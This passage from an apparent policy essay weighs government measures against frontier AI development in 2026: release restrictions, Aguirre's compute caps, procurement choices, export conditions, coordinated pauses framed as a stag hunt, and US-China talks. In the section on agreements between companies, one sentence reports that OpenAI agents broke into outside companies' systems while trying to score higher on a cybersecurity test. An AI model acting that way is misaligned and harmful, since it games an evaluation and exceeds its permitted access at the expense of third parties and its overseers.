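The withdrawal probably did little to Anthropic's research budget. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the two models brought in a third of that, and no customers switched to Anthropic's other models, 19 days without them cost about $800 million. At the middle estimate of ρ, that would reduce research spending by about $240 million, less than a week of what Anthropic was spending on research compute. The order may have done more harm inside the company, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share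 of technical staff at leading laboratories at up to 70 percent, though some of those people will have become American citizens.

OpenAI was next to limit a release. On 26 June, at the government's request, it made GPT-5.6 available only to a small group of partners, then waited until July for approval of a broad launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had also begun choosing which companies got early access, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

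Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the political right. The government finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

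In practice, then, American companies need the government's consent to release their strongest models, but they don't get the published standards and right of appeal that usually come with a licence. At the time of the withdrawal, Lawfare noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Restricting one company does little to ease commercial pressure, because its rivals keep selling.

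The withdrawal also encouraged foreign buyers to look elsewhere. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. Japan's Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the ban, but only the marketing could have been a response, because a model cannot be trained overnight. If such advertising works, more foreign adopters will use models that earn American laboratories nothing, which lowers λ.

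In China, review before release has coexisted with fast adoption. Companies there must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering a model to the public, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. But the review does not cover training, so it has not kept Chinese laboratories from pursuing AGI.

### Aguirre's cap on computation

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has a detailed plan for getting the benefits of AI without AGI. Aguirre (2023) argues that humanity should close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. He would still allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these qualities. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be far better than any biologist at that task but unable to do anything else.

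In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes limiting models to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second when running. Built-in chip features could help enforce these limits by capping a chip's speed, blocking connections to unapproved chips, and producing cryptographic proof of how much computation a training run used. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable.

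The training limit is only twice the number of operations used to train Grok 4. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, they now take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The limit would then probably rule out new models as large as those the leading companies are already training.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would count the computation used to train a large model toward the total for any model distilled from it, so a company could not train a giant model in private and sell small copies of it. But it would not count trial models discarded as failures. Final training runs take only a small part of research compute, so most of the work that customers now pay for would stay legal. ρ might hardly change, because companies would spend the money on getting more capability from each operation instead of on larger runs.

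The main objection is that a fixed cap weakens as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, while training runs grow fivefold. Developers now gain the equivalent of 15 times as much computation each year, and under the cap they would still gain three times as much. If ability rises with the logarithm of computation, progress would continue at about 40 percent of its present speed, and after three years a legal model could do what would take 27 times the cap today. Some small models match the previous year's frontier models, which suggests that the problem is real. A regulator could lower the cap every year, but it would eventually apply to models that hospitals already relied on.

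The limit on running speed raises a different problem. It equals the rated peak speed of about 50,000 H100 chips, while OpenAI used the equivalent of roughly 870,000 to serve customers in 2025. If a regulator counted every copy of a popular model as one system, the limit would stop ordinary adoption. If it counted each copy separately, a company could legally run thousands of agents that worked together on AI research. Aguirre measures the rate by the speed of the whole cluster running the model, so the limit's effect would depend heavily on what counted as a cluster.

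Still, a cap limits frontier development much more directly than a release licence does, and it leaves most adoption unrestricted. Aguirre expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry under the caps. Companies could no longer compete for customers by training ever larger models, so they would compete more on price and reliability.

A cap in one country would be hard to sustain. If American progress fell to 40 percent of its present speed and Chinese labs kept their pace, China's seven-month lag would disappear in about a year. In practice, catching up would probably take longer, because Chinese labs depend on foreign chips and learn from American models. Washington could try to use those chips to impose the cap abroad, but that would give Chinese chipmakers a stronger incentive to develop replacements.

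### Buying older or smaller models

Governments could also change what they buy and subsidise. The table compares three ways a ministry could spend $100 million a year on AI assistants, using invented prices and the earlier middle estimates for ρ, κ and crowding out.

| The ministry's choice | Paid to frontier companies | Change in frontier research |
|---|---|---|
| The newest assistants from a frontier laboratory | $80m | about +$36m |
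| Last year's version, at half the price | $40m | about +$18m |
| An open-weight model, with $30m of the budget spent on chips | nothing | about –$5m |

Buying last year's model from the same company reduces research funding only because the older model is cheaper. It also eases commercial pressure, as in the earlier example of a country that used only two-year-old models.

In the United States, by contrast, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 tells national security agencies to work with industry to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. In practice, the armed forces often use old models. Graylin writes that accrediting a model for classified work can take over 12 months, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old Claude model. If those reports are right, the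 military did a demanding job without the newest models, though the planners might have done it better with them.

Private companies buy most AI, so government purchasing has limited reach. A tax credit for small firms could favour open-weight models, but big companies would pay for the best coding agents even without a subsidy.

### Conditions on export support

The American export programme has no capability test for models. The Commerce Department could add one and refuse to support packages that include the newest frontier models, which would lower λ. It could also stop asking partner countries to invest in American data centres, which would reduce the outside capital going to frontier development.

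At the middle estimates for the programme, such a condition would achieve almost nothing, because λ is already only about 0.1. It would matter more for the plan to promote OpenAI and Anthropic as national champions. A rule that supported only models at least six months old would reduce these companies' sales to buyers with the hardest jobs.

Conditions on chip licences could do more. Commerce could license chips for a foreign data centre only if they were used to serve models to users, not to train them, and check compliance using the kind of proof that Aguirre wants chips to provide. The November rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres is similar, but it limits how much computing power they can rent, whether for training or for serving.

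Such conditions also work only if a company can be held to them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Washington can cut off Brazil's access to Fable, but not to copies of Ergo already downloaded there.

### Agreements between companies

Several leading companies now say they would slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents broke into outside companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman told interviewers that OpenAI had paused its training after the incident and that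 developers might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected, but did not promise, to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. That condition covers every serious rival. Mowshowitz reads the company's October filing to investors the same way. In his summary, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whether or not others do, but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does.

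According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that the June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. A LessWrong post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, questions the claim that a pause by one company would be useless. It suggests that Elon Musk, who often calls superintelligence dangerous, might cooperate if another company became serious about stopping.

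A simple game shows what Anthropic's condition implies. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If a company gets 3 for racing alone, it prefers to slow down as long as it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and good inspections could be enough to make an agreement hold. Anthropic's statement describes a company in this situation. If a company instead gets 5 for racing alone, it does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement needs penalties to hold. Graylin thinks the commercial competition between the United States and China is also a stag hunt, repeated many times, but that the national security competition is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

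Wider adoption gives companies more customers to win, which raises what each earns by racing while its rival holds back. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 3.5 in the game, each company must be 80 percent sure that the other will slow down before it will do so itself. If the payoff is above 4, each will race even if it is certain the other will slow down. An adoption drive can therefore make an agreement harder to reach even if it adds nothing to research budgets.

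American antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. The Lawfare article that quotes Anthropic argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could give them clearer protection.

Anthropic's managers would be freer than most to keep such an agreement. Under the share structure in its filing, a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. Outside investors therefore cannot vote the managers out for slowing down. But the company can meet its compute commitments only if customers keep buying. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain after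 a missed revenue target.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In autumn 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI but did not agree to limit it. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control.

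Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

Neither government's announcements cover the size of training runs, the pace of releases or the sale of AI abroad. The incident channel could still weaken the argument's last premise, that rivals speed up when they see progress. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could use it to explain that the break-in was an accident before anyone treated it as an attack. But a channel for accidents gives neither side much reassurance about the other's deliberate plans.

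An agreement to limit training would require both governments to know where the large clusters are and what they are used for. This is easier to check than how many people use chatbots, because a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks in buildings that draw as much power as a city. The two governments could in principle limit training runs and still compete for customers.

### Whether adopters will oppose limits

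Critics of adoption strategies can also argue that adoption makes frontier development politically harder to limit. Once millions of people and thousands of firms depend on AI, they will resist any policy that might take it away, and AI companies will have more money to spend on lobbying. A government that planned to promote adoption now and limit the frontier later might by then lack the votes for limits.

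The June withdrawal offers some support. Anthropic complained that officials had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and the government restored it within three weeks. Lawfare noted that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. But Anthropic had also made commitments to the Commerce Department by then, so the quick reversal does not show that customers forced it.

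Companies that favour limits face political risks too. Anthropic warns investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

The elections of November 2026 went against the critics' prediction. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The newsletter Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. Adoption had evidently created opponents as well as supporters, including workers who expected to lose their jobs to AI agents.

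The result is an imperfect test of public opinion on the frontier race. Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In a year when one party wins by wide margins, a campaign group can look effective just because it backed that party's candidates. Voters angry about electricity bills may want fewer data centres without caring what the remaining ones train. In June, New York's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres, which would restrict the supply of chips for both hospitals and frontier research.

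Transformer expects strong AI legislation to be much more likely in the new Congress, though it would still need Trump's signature. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. That power would apply to models already in use, so the firms that depend on them would have good reason to oppose it. A limit on future training runs would not affect a hospital satisfied with its current model, and the strongest opposition would come from the few companies that wanted to train larger models.
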